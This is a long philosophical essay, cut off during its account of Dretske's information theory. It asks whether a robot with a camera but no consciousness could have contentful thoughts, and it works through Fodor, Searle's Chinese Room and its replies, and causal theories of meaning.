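# Whether a program with sensors but no consciousness could have meaningful thoughts

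## Thought, truth and computation before 1980

The belief that a dog is asleep on the porch is about a dog, and what is on the porch makes it true or false. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The word has nothing special to do with intending to act, since hopes, fears and memories have intentionality too. What gives a physical system this property is an old question. It took on a new form in the middle of the twentieth century, when engineers began to build machines that store symbols and derive further symbols from them. The question became whether such symbols mean something in their own right, as thoughts do, or only to the people who use the machine.

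Many philosophers have thought that causal links to the world could give a program's thoughts meaning, and detailed theories of this kind appeared between about 1977 and 1990. Others think that meaning requires a conscious subject. John Searle came to share this view some time after publishing his Chinese Room argument in 1980, which describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. Both groups were responding to the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is the processing of internal representations by rules that depend only on the representations' form.

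### The corridor robot

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines between wards. A camera films the corridor ahead, and when a dog is there, image-recognition software switches on a symbol in the robot's memory that the engineers have labeled D. The program also has a rule that if D is on and a delivery is due, the robot waits. When a therapy dog comes round the corner, D switches on and the robot stands still until the dog has gone.

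Suppose someone hangs a life-size photograph of a Labrador at the end of the corridor. D comes on and the robot waits, although there is no dog. It is natural to say the robot has made a mistake, because the engineer introduced D to stand for a dog in the corridor, which makes D false. But a colleague who had documented D as "dog-shaped pattern in view" would count the same event as a success, and the robot would have behaved identically under either piece of documentation. So D is false given what the engineer takes it to mean, but it is much less clear whether D is true or false for the robot.

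The content of a mental state is what it represents. If Ann believes that a dog is in the corridor and Ben hopes so, their states are of different kinds but have the same content. A state's truth condition is how the world must be for its content to be true. Ann's belief is true if a dog is in the corridor. A thought can also be about something that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives thoughts about Harry Potter and thoughts about Manhattan as examples of intentionality.

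A sign that reads "Beware of the dog" is about a dog only because readers of English use those marks that way. Philosophers call this kind of aboutness derived intentionality. When a mail carrier reads the sign and thinks of a dog, the thought has original intentionality, because it is about a dog without anyone having to interpret it. The engineer's documentation gives D derived intentionality, and the dispute is over whether D could have original intentionality as well.

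Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to smell a wet dog. By stipulation, the corridor robot has no experience at all, so it does not see the dog in the way a nurse does. Whether some other machine could be conscious is a separate question. If D can still mean dog in this robot, then at least one sort of meaning does not depend on experience.

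### Turing, Putnam and Fodor

The modern idea of a machine that works on symbols comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. The table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based only on the machine's internal state and the scanned symbol. Turing also described a universal machine, which can carry out the table of any other Turing machine when that table is on its tape. Ned Block writes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the universal machine contains, in mathematical form, the essence of the programmable digital computer.

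In a 1948 report, Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of simple written instructions that a person could carry out by hand in place of a machine. The operator need not know how to play, or even that the game is chess, and can receive or produce a string such as "N-QB7" without knowing what it means. Two years later Turing proposed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block classes this as a behaviorist definition of intelligence, since it depends only on the machine's output. Such a test can't determine what an internal symbol means, because two machines could give the same answers through quite different internal states.

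From 1960 onward, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states stand to the brain roughly as the states in a Turing machine's table stand to its hardware. His proposal was a form of functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. A doorstop is a doorstop because of what it does, so it can be a rubber wedge or a brick. In the same way, functionalists hold, a creature with no neurons could be in pain or have beliefs. In the simplest version of the theory, according to Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*, mental states are identical to total states of a Turing machine. Functionalists thought their theory improved on behaviorism, which they believed ascribed minds to things that had none.

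Block thought that functionalism had the same fault. In his 1978 thought experiment, the citizens of China telephone one another from prepared lists, so that their calls copy the pattern of firing in a brain that is in pain. If causal role is all there is to pain, the population as a whole should be in pain, which seems absurd to many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same experiment can be run on understanding or any other mental state, though Block was mainly concerned with feeling. The corridor robot feels nothing by stipulation, so an objection from missing pain counts against its having beliefs only if nothing can have beliefs unless it can feel. A functionalist about belief can accept everything Block says about pain and still maintain that D, which dogs switch on and which makes the robot wait, has at least the beginnings of a belief's causal role.

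Jerry Fodor, who had been Putnam's student, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking takes place in a system of inner symbols. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, these symbols are structured much like sentences, with a syntax and with complex symbols whose meanings depend on the meanings of their parts. Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) separated two claims that psychologists tended to treat as one. The first is the representational theory of mind, on which to believe that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to an inner representation with the content that Marvin is melancholy. A different representation would make it a thought about Sam instead, while a different relation would make it a hope or a doubt about Marvin.

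The second, stronger claim is the computational theory of mind proper. It adds that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. Fodor calls this the formality condition and explains it, with some embarrassment, in terms of the "shapes" of symbols. An operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Rotating a mental image would count, even though an image has no obvious grammar. Fodor concedes that the notion remains "intuitive and metaphoric", but it is clear enough for digital computers. A circuit compares patterns of voltages, and what the patterns stand for does not affect the result.

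### From truths to truths

Modern logic explains how a process with no access to truth can lead from true beliefs to other true beliefs, as good reasoning does. Without this explanation, the computational theory would look like a poor theory of reasoning, because such a process would seem able to do this only by luck. The explanation is the main reason the theory attracted so many people.

Consider the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q. Suppose the robot's memory holds two strings, "D" and "D → B". The engineers read "D" as "a dog is in the corridor", "B" as "the corridor is blocked", and the arrow as "if … then". The program looks for a string with an arrow in it and compares the part to the left of the arrow, character by character, with the other strings in memory. If one of them matches, the program copies the part to the right of the arrow onto a new line. In this case it finds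 "D → B", matches "D", and writes "B".

Nowhere does this procedure refer to dogs or corridors, or to truth. Yet it can never lead from true strings to a false one, so long as the arrow has its usual logical reading, on which "D → B" is false only when D is true and B is false:

| D | B | D → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

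The two premises, D and D → B, are both true in the first row only, and in that row B is true as well. So the procedure preserves truth, and it does so by matching shapes. An engineer can build a physical device that matches shapes. If the brain is such a device, then one and the same process can be a chain of physical causes and a piece of valid reasoning, which for several centuries had looked like two incompatible descriptions. (Deduction is the favorable case, to be sure. Fodor later came to doubt that the account would stretch to ordinary reasoning about the best explanation of some evidence, where almost anything a person believes might turn out to be relevant.)

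The result depends on two conditions. First, the premises must be true. When the photograph of the Labrador switches on D, the machine writes "B" exactly as before, but B may well be false. Second, the strings must have an interpretation. Without one, the procedure only produces marks from other marks, and there are no truths for it to preserve.

The procedure slightly restricts what the arrow can mean, but not what the letters can mean. If the arrow meant "or", the procedure would sometimes go from truths to a falsehood. When D is true and B is false, "D" and "D or B" are both true, and the machine would still write "B". Someone who assumes that the machine reasons well can therefore rule out "or". But the table does not depend on what D and B stand for, and the proof works equally well if D means that the king is in check and B means that White must respond. The inference is valid because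 it holds for every reading of the letters, so its validity gives no reason to prefer one reading over another.

### The war and the chess game

Fodor argued in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) that even a large program, with thousands of interlocking rules, can fit more than one subject matter, just as a toy program with two letters can. In his example, one computer simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another runs a game of chess, yet the machines' internal careers could be "identical, step by step". Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, traces the example to a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey.

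A program might contain an instruction that compares the numbers in two registers and, if they are equal, deletes an entry from a list. A chess programmer reads the numbers as squares on the board and the deletion as the capture of a knight. A military analyst running the same program reads them as map coordinates and the deletion as the loss of an artillery battery. If every instruction can be read both ways, and the readings fit together, then the machine is a chess machine or a war machine because of how people use its output, not because of anything that happens inside it.

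The argument requires only that a chess program could also simulate that war, though perhaps no one has written one that does. Rapaport collects real cases that are less extreme. A method for analyzing X-ray diffraction data also solves Sudoku puzzles, with a few modifications. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure and thought they were talking about lattice theory. He told them the solution to their problem in mathematical terms, and they understood it as chemistry.

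An example that Rapaport takes from the philosopher Michael Rescorla bears more directly on truth. A machine running a short program to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers is given the numerals "115" and "20" and prints "5". In base 10 this is correct, since 5 is the largest number that divides both 115 and 20. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, which have no common divisor greater than 1, so the answer "5" is wrong. The choice of interpretation therefore determines whether the machine's answer is right as well as what it is about, and whether the machine is right is also what is in doubt when the photograph sets off D.

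According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Fodor's target in 1978 was artificial intelligence in general, and in particular procedural semantics, a theory of meaning modelled on programming languages. In Johnson-Laird's *Procedural semantics* (1977), the central metaphor for understanding a sentence is "compile and execute", meaning that a hearer turns the sentence into something like a program and then runs it. The war-and-chess example indicates why this does not settle what the sentence is about. A compiler translates one set of symbols into another that the hardware can run. The translation carries meaning across only if one of the sets already has a meaning, and the new symbols are as open to a second reading as the old ones.

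The corridor robot has a camera, whereas the war simulation and the chess program that share every internal step have no sensors. Dogs, not chess positions, switch on D, which is a good reason to think that D is about dogs. Causal theories of meaning start from this point. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the program alone determines what its symbols mean, because the camera's link to dogs is a fact about the robot's surroundings and not a step in its computation.

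### Methodological solipsism

Fodor had considered machines with sensors and thought the sensors made no difference to psychology. He describes a Turing machine with "oracles", which stand in for the senses and write on the machine's tape in response to the energies that strike them. The later steps of the computation depend only on what is on the tape, not on how it got there, so it makes no difference to them whether the oracle is a working sense organ or a typewriter operated by a demon who wants to deceive the machine. Similarly, if an engineer unplugged the robot's camera and switched on D by hand, every later step would be the same.

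Fodor calls the resulting approach to psychology methodological solipsism, a phrase he borrowed from Putnam. The psychologist describes what goes on in a mind as if the outside world did not exist. Fodor's example is Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which arranged imaginary blocks on request, reported their positions and discussed its plans in something close to English. The programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, and Fodor describes the result as a computer that "dreams that it's a robot" and whose beliefs are all false.

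That last remark is hard to reconcile with another example in the same paper, in which a machine answers a baseball question by typing that Robin Roberts won 28 games. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. A programmer may read the output as a statement about Roberts, but the machine has no access to that interpretation. If he is right, it is hard to see how Winograd's program could have false beliefs about blocks, since a symbol with no content is neither true nor false. The baseball example is the more careful of the two, and it leads to the stricter conclusion that computation alone gives a machine neither true nor false beliefs.

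Fodor's main argument for ignoring the world in psychology is that people act on how they represent things to themselves. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, but he would have been horrified at the idea of marrying his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. To predict what he will do, psychologists need to know which representation he is acting on. Knowing only that he wants to marry a certain woman is of little help. A theory that sorts thoughts by the form of the inner symbol can distinguish the two representations. On this view, when the aim is to explain behavior, a difference in content generally shows up as a difference in form.

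Fodor accepts that there are exceptions. When Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", their thoughts have the same form, but one may be true and the other false. The same can happen with robots. Suppose two corridor robots from the same production line work on different floors, D is on in both, and the engineers read D as "there is a dog in this corridor". If there is a dog on the second floor and only a photograph of one on the third, the two tokens of D (its occurrences in the two robots) have the same form and the same effects, but one is true and the other false. Putnam had made a similar point in 1975 by imagining a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a compound other than H₂O. He supposed that its inhabitants match us particle for particle, yet they never think about water.

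So form is enough to explain why both robots stop, but it does not determine what would make D true. Devitt (1991) discusses the resulting puzzle in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*. If mental processes depend only on form, it is unclear why psychology should describe thoughts by their content at all. Fodor answered in 1980 that psychologists can go on doing so because content and form correspond closely enough for explaining behavior. Even if he is right, his answer assumes that the inner symbols have content, and the computational theory does not explain how they get it.

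Fodor wrote that his thoughts about Robin Roberts are about Roberts presumably because of how the two men are causally situated in the world. But he doubted that anyone could make a science of this relation. Such a science would need laws that connect thoughts with their objects, and those laws would require scientific descriptions of the objects. For example, to say how thoughts about salt depend on salt, one must be able to describe salt as sodium chloride, which chemists had to discover. Such a science could therefore not be completed until the other sciences had described everything that people can think about.

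This argument sets a very high standard. Fodor is probably right that there are no laws about pencils as such, but dogs are a biological kind. The engineers can find out what reliably switches on D, and under what lighting, long before zoology is complete. A modest theory of what D means might need only that. Fodor did not stay pessimistic for long, and by 1990 he had published his own causal theory of content.

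## Searle's room and the robot with a camera (1980 to 2002)

Two issues after Fodor's paper on methodological solipsism, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a much more direct attack on the idea that a program is enough for a mind. Searle called his target strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

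Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger can infer that he did not, and Schank's program could also answer questions whose answers were not stated in the story. It relied on a "script", a stored description of what normally happens in restaurants.

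Searle imagines doing this program's work himself, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and could not reliably tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with further rules about which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the shapes he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

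The rules are so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and these answers look equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, whereas in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. He has everything a program could give him, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks. The operator of Turing's paper chess machine was in much the same position, but Turing had not drawn this conclusion. When critics pointed out that understanding comes in degrees, Searle replied that his understanding of German was partial, but the computer's understanding was zero.

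### What a program alone cannot do

Searle later set out a more general argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version from 1984 with three premises, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

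The room is meant to support the third premise. Fodor's war-and-chess example also supports it, without relying on what a man in a room would understand. If the same program fits a war and a chess game equally well, the program cannot determine which of them its symbols are about. In a commentary published with Searle's article, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have the beliefs of the brain's owner.

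Other critics attacked the first premise. David Chalmers offered a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to treat baking as if it had only the properties of the written recipe. A running program is likewise a physical process with causes and effects. The point is fair, but it helps strong AI less than it seems to, because a recipe specifies flour and butter, whereas a program can run on almost any material. Searle could therefore accept that a running computer has more than formal properties and maintain that the additional properties belong to the particular machine, not to the program.

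Searle had made the limits of his claim clear in 1980, in a series of questions and answers. He said that a machine could think, because people are machines, and that a manufactured machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain. He also said that a digital computer could think, if that means anything that one can correctly describe as running a program, since he thought people fit this description as well. He denied only that something could think "solely in virtue of" being a computer with the right program.

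The phrase excludes the claim that a certain program guarantees understanding in any machine that runs it, whatever the machine's material or surroundings. A single system that runs the program without understanding would refute that claim. Another system might still understand, partly because it runs the program. Similarly, a key opens a lock partly because of its shape, but a key of the same shape made of butter would not open it, so the shape is relevant but not sufficient. Searle did suspect that programs were irrelevant to his understanding of English, though he admitted that the room suggested this without demonstrating it.

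Suppose the corridor robot's symbol D means dog because dogs switch the symbol on through the camera. D would then get its meaning partly from the camera, not from the program alone. This is compatible with Searle's conclusion about programs, so he needed a separate argument about robots to rule it out.

### A second mind in the same head

The most common response to the room, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. Searle also found it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could together understand what the man does not. He added that if an input, an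 output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

Dennett complained in The New York Review of Books that the remark about bits of paper showed that Searle had misunderstood the reply. The memorizing man is the more serious answer, but it assumes that if a person does not understand something, no system within that person can understand it. This assumption is weak because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of the brain solve tensor equations when people catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball could not solve a tensor equation.

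Several philosophers developed this into what is now called the virtual mind reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole imagined people outside the room asking more personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or what the speaker thinks of Mao. The answers would come from the program and its database, and would not give Searle's height or his opinion of Mao. Cole also imagined a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, where the Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker seem to have different memories and each denies knowing the other's language. If anyone understands these conversations, it is not the man doing the calculations, so his failure to understand them is not evidence that nobody does. Tim Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing at the same time, and Block compared the case to multiple personality.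 Haugeland argued that the man merely carries out the operations that are supposed to produce another mind, so he should not expect to find that mind's thoughts among his own.

The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a "disembodied" understanding could accompany the man's calculations without making any difference to his own consciousness. The idea is strange, but its mere possibility is enough to defeat Searle's inference from the man's ignorance to the absence of any understanding at all. The critics do not, however, give a positive reason to think that there is a second mind.

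They also don't explain what its symbols would mean. If a second mind existed only through the man's calculations, in a room with no windows, something would still have to make its word for hamburger refer to hamburgers rather than to something else that fits the same rules. One suggestion is that symbols get their meaning from their connections with one another. A state might represent kiwis, for instance, because of its links to states that represent birds and being flightless. But those states need meanings too, and if the whole network fits another subject equally well, adding more links of the same kind won't determine which subject the symbols are about. So even if a whole system can understand what the man does not, the problem of the war and the chess game remains.

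### Water pipes, magnets and microchips

Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that simulates each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while the speaker understands a story. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous system of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and once the man has turned the right valves, an answer in Chinese comes out. The man does not understand Chinese, Searle wrote, and neither do the pipes. In the original room, Searle could report that he himself understood nothing, but here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he relies on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things.

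Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, challenged such intuitions in *Scientific American* in 1990. They imagined a skeptic who waves a magnet in a dark room to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The magnet should produce such waves, but the skeptic sees no light and declares the theory false. The psychologist Steven Pinker later explained that the waves are there but oscillate far too slowly for human eyes to see. A man shuffling symbols by hand might likewise be producing understanding too slowly for anyone to recognize it.

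The luminous room is a good warning against trusting a first impression of an unfamiliar process, but it is a weaker defense of strong AI. Maxwell's theory explains why faster oscillations produce visible light, and no comparable theory explains why faster symbol processing should give the symbols a meaning. Running the war simulation a million times faster would not make it any more about the war. The Churchlands themselves agreed that Searle's room does not understand Chinese. They thought it used the wrong kind of computation and preferred networks of simple units that work in parallel, as neurons do.

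In response, Searle described a Chinese gym full of English speakers, each following a small part of the instructions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he thought it obvious that nobody in the gym understands Chinese and that the group as a whole doesn't either. The first claim is hard to deny, but it is poor evidence for the second. The Churchlands pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does.

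Searle thought people understand things because of their biology. In 1990 he added a fourth premise, that brains cause minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. "Equivalent" here means only that the thing must also be able to cause minds, so the conclusion does not settle which materials can do so. Searle compared intentionality to milk, which nobody expects to get from a computer simulation of lactation. Yet he allowed that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of quite different stuff, and he called this an empirical question. He did not identify the property of neurons that makes the difference.

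The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace the cells of someone's brain with microchips, a few at a time, and each chip responds to every input exactly as the old cell did. The person goes on talking as before. But if meaning depends on the biology of neurons and chips lack what is needed, the person would, in words quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn thought this consequence odd enough to count against Searle. The encyclopedia also gives a version in which Searle himself, working by radio from the Chinese Room, controls the replacements for the failing neurons of a patient called Otto. Nobody else would notice a difference, and it is hard to say when or why Otto would.

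Searle could accept the consequence, or he could hold that these particular chips have the right causal powers. Still, Pylyshyn's case makes it difficult to believe that the material matters for its own sake. The case is less helpful for thinking about a robot that has no experience, because Otto starts out conscious and his eyes and ears connect him to the world throughout. If he still means something by his words at the end, he may still be conscious too. The case therefore gives no reason to think that meaning could remain after consciousness was lost.

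### Whether a wall runs a program

In the 1990s Searle decided he had conceded too much in 1980. He had assumed that computers really do process symbols and had denied only that this is enough for thought. Now he argued that symbols and programs exist only relative to an observer. Physics describes voltages and masses but not 1s and 0s, which a person can assign to anything. On this view, even the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in their movements matches the program's structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called this an obvious point that he should have seen ten years earlier. If he was right, thinking cannot consist in computation, because whether a person is thinking does not depend on how someone else describes them.

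It would also seem to undermine the case for the robot, since D would be a symbol only because the engineers treat it as one. Chalmers, Block and Haugeland all replied that a computer needs more than a sequence of states that someone can match to a program. The robot, for example, has a rule that if D is on and a delivery is due, it waits. One morning both conditions hold, and the robot waits. An observer could pick two successive states of the corridor wall, label the first "D on, delivery due" and the second "waiting", and claim that the wall had followed the rule.

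But the rule also covers mornings when the corridor is empty. If no dog had been there, the robot would have driven on. There is no reason to think that the wall would in that case have gone into a state the observer had already labeled "driving on". A system runs a program only if its causal structure makes all of these "what if" statements true, and engineers can test for this by changing the input. Haugeland added that a system must be able to write its symbols and read them back reliably, which rules out chance patterns in a wall.

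This seems enough to answer the claim that anything computes everything, but it still leaves some choice of description. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for true, but "or" if high stands for false. No fact about the circuit makes one labeling the correct one. Its causes and effects are the same under either labeling, or with no labels at all. A causal theory of meaning needs only these causes and effects. A dog in the corridor triggers a physical state in the robot that stops its wheels, whether or not anyone calls that state a symbol.

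### The man inside the robot

At Yale, Searle had heard the robot reply, a version of the proposal about D. It imagines a computer controlling a robot with a television camera for eyes and working arms and legs, so that the robot does something very much like perceiving, walking, hammering nails and eating. Defenders of the reply said that such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding.

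Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has tacitly conceded that thinking is more than symbol processing, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He is right, and that point alone would be enough as an objection to strong AI. But he went on to argue that the camera and limbs add nothing to the robot's understanding. He imagined the man from the room inside the robot, in place of its computer. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. He knows neither of these facts and only matches shapes according to his rules. Searle concluded that the man has no thoughts about what is in front of the robot, and that the robot has no intentional states at all and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

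The same substitution works for the corridor robot. A man sits in place of the processor, and when a dog comes round the corner, the camera's software drops a card with a squiggle on it into his tray. Under his rulebook, he must pull a lever if this squiggle and a certain squoggle are both in the tray. Both are there, so he pulls it and the robot stops. He could do this job for years without learning that the squiggle has anything to do with dogs.

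So the man does not learn what the symbol means, but this does not settle whether the symbol means anything in the robot. The suggestion was that D means dog because dogs switch it on, not that the robot's processor knew what D meant, and dogs still cause the card to drop into the tray. The man's ignorance shows that the card has no meaning only if whatever handles a symbol must understand it. Brains do not meet that requirement, since no neuron involved in a nurse's thought about the therapy dog knows anything about dogs.

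Searle did not think a causal link between a symbol and a thing would give the symbol meaning. In answer to his critics, he imagined that the symbol for egg foo yung in the room really was causally connected to egg foo yung. The man has no way of knowing this, so the symbol remains an uninterpreted shape to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett thought Searle had confused getting meaning from form with getting consciousness of meaning from form. Searle is right about the man, but if a state can have content without anyone being aware of it, the man's lack of awareness does not show that D has no content. Searle came to deny that a state can have content in this way, but he needed further arguments about consciousness, which he published in the 1990s.

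Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, made a related criticism in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought it a category mistake to look for understanding in the robot's "pseudo-brain", the part that Searle plays. A person understands English, and the brain makes this possible. Boden also denied that programs are pure form. She argued that a program has a "toehold in semantics" because it makes a machine do things. This gives some reason to connect D with obstacles, since D makes the robot wait. But D has the same effect whether the robot meets a dog or a photograph of a Labrador.

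Tim Crane suggested in *The Mechanical Mind* (1995) that if the man memorized the rules and went out to live among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols mean. This is plausible, and it fits Crane's conclusion that meaning might begin to arise once the outside world can affect the room. But the man would learn their meanings by noticing what people are doing when they use each symbol, as any conscious and curious adult would. His success would not show that a program in a machine without experience could get meaning in the same way.

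Searle also argued that if a robot behaved just like a person, everyone would naturally suppose that it had thoughts. But on learning that a man inside was shuffling symbols he did not understand, they would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Many people probably would, but the man makes the example hard to judge, because he is the only obvious candidate for a mind in the robot and he doesn't know what it is doing. An engineer who opens up the ordinary corridor robot finds only a processor whose state changes when dogs appear, and she still has to decide whether that is enough for the state to be about dogs.

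Searle has a stronger argument if he asks why a causal connection should be enough for meaning. A doorbell rings when visitors press the button, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about visitors. Similarly, the camera connects D with dogs, but that connection alone doesn't give D a meaning. The thought experiment therefore does not refute the robot reply, but the people who gave the reply had not explained what makes some causal connections meaningful and others not.

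This was close to Fodor's position in his 1980 commentary, *Searle on What Only Brains Can Do*. He agreed with Searle about programs but not about robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it, and that a connection through a man sitting in the robot's head is not the right kind. On this view, Searle had shown at most that one kind of connection fails, and had wrongly concluded that every kind does.

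Fodor's logical point is correct, though he may have conceded more than he needed to. With the man in place, the card still appears when there is a dog, and the robot still stops. If reliable connections like these give D its meaning, the card also means dog, and the man just does not know it. Anyone who claims that he breaks the link needs to explain why a link through a person's deliberate actions should not count when a link through a circuit does.

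In *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room* (1991), Fodor instead argued that the man is not running the program at all. In a real Turing machine, each symbol directly causes the next step, whereas in the room the man reads the symbol and decides to obey the rule. Fodor concluded that the room does not run the same program as a Chinese speaker's brain, so it can't show that something with the brain's program would fail to understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle's reply that this was "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument. Searle said Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the program precisely because he sets out to carry it out.

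Searle has the stronger argument in this exchange. Turing wrote instructions for human "computers" during the Second World War, and presumably at least some of them carried out a program. Functionalists usually say that it does not matter what performs the steps as long as it does so reliably, so Fodor would have had to explain why a person is an exception.

His 1980 objection was stronger but incomplete because, as he admitted, nobody could yet say what the right causal connections were. The corridor robot's camera connects D with dogs, but also with photographs of dogs. A theory of the right connection would have to explain why D is true when a dog triggers it and false when a photograph does.

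## Meaning from causal links to the world (1977 to 1990)

Dennis Stampe had published an early theory of this kind in 1977, three years before Searle's article. In one of his examples, someone takes a picture of Judy, who has an identical twin named Trudy. The picture looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance can't be what makes it a picture of Judy. If the camera shook, the picture might not look much like either twin, but it would still be a picture of Judy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, this seems to be because she, unlike Trudy, played the right kind of causal part in producing it.

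Resemblance also runs in both directions, as Fodor noted in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. Causation usually runs one way, and it can single out an individual. A tiger's tracks were caused by that tiger, not by another that looks just like it.

Putnam used stranger examples in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In one, an ant leaves a line in the sand that looks like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never had anything to do with Churchill, and Putnam denied that its line depicts him. The article *Brains in a Vat* examines this example critically. Putnam also imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat, where a computer sends its nerve endings the signals an ordinary life would have produced. Its thoughts follow the same course as those of a person who sees trees, but trees have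 had no part in causing them. Putnam concluded that the brain's word "tree" does not refer to trees. For the same reason, its word "vat" does not refer to vats, so it cannot even have the true thought that it is a brain in a vat.

Putnam meant this as an answer to skeptics who say that we might all be such brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is far from clear what the argument proves. Even if the argument fails against skeptics, its premise that the brain in the vat has no thoughts about trees matters here. The brain is presumably conscious, and its experiences are just like those of someone looking at a tree. If Putnam is right about the premise, experience is not enough for thoughts about trees. That leaves open whether experience is necessary, and whether causal links would be enough without it.

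### Smoke, spots and sentences

Smoke in a forest means fire, and certain spots mean measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and it cannot be false. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The sentence "Colleen has measles" is different, because it means that Colleen has measles even when she is well. Thoughts, like sentences, can be false. A causal theory of content starts from a relation that does not allow for error, so it has to explain how thoughts can be wrong.

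A causal theory also has to explain meaning without using words like "means", "about" or "intends". The causal theorists wanted conditions that a physicist or an engineer could check. The British philosopher Paul Grice had explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the effect the speaker intends it to have on an audience. That may be a good account of speech, but it can't explain where content comes from, because an intention already has content.

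### Dretske's condition

The most precise early proposal came from Fred Dretske, who taught at the University of Wisconsin, where much of this work began. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a channel can carry. The engineers' theory deals in averages and ignores what any particular message is about. Dretske wanted to define what a single signal tells its receiver. His definition, as restated by Dretske (1983) in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is roughly this:

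A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F, given r and k, is 1, while the probability given k alone is less than 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. For example, a chess player who knows that a knight is on one of two squares can work out that it is on the second by learning that it is not on the first. For the corridor robot, s is the corridor, F is the property of having a dog in it, and r is the symbol D being on.

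The probabilities have to reflect lawful connections, not coincidences. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its own room but not about the house next door, even if that house is also at 72°F, because the reading would have been the same had the neighbors turned their heating off.

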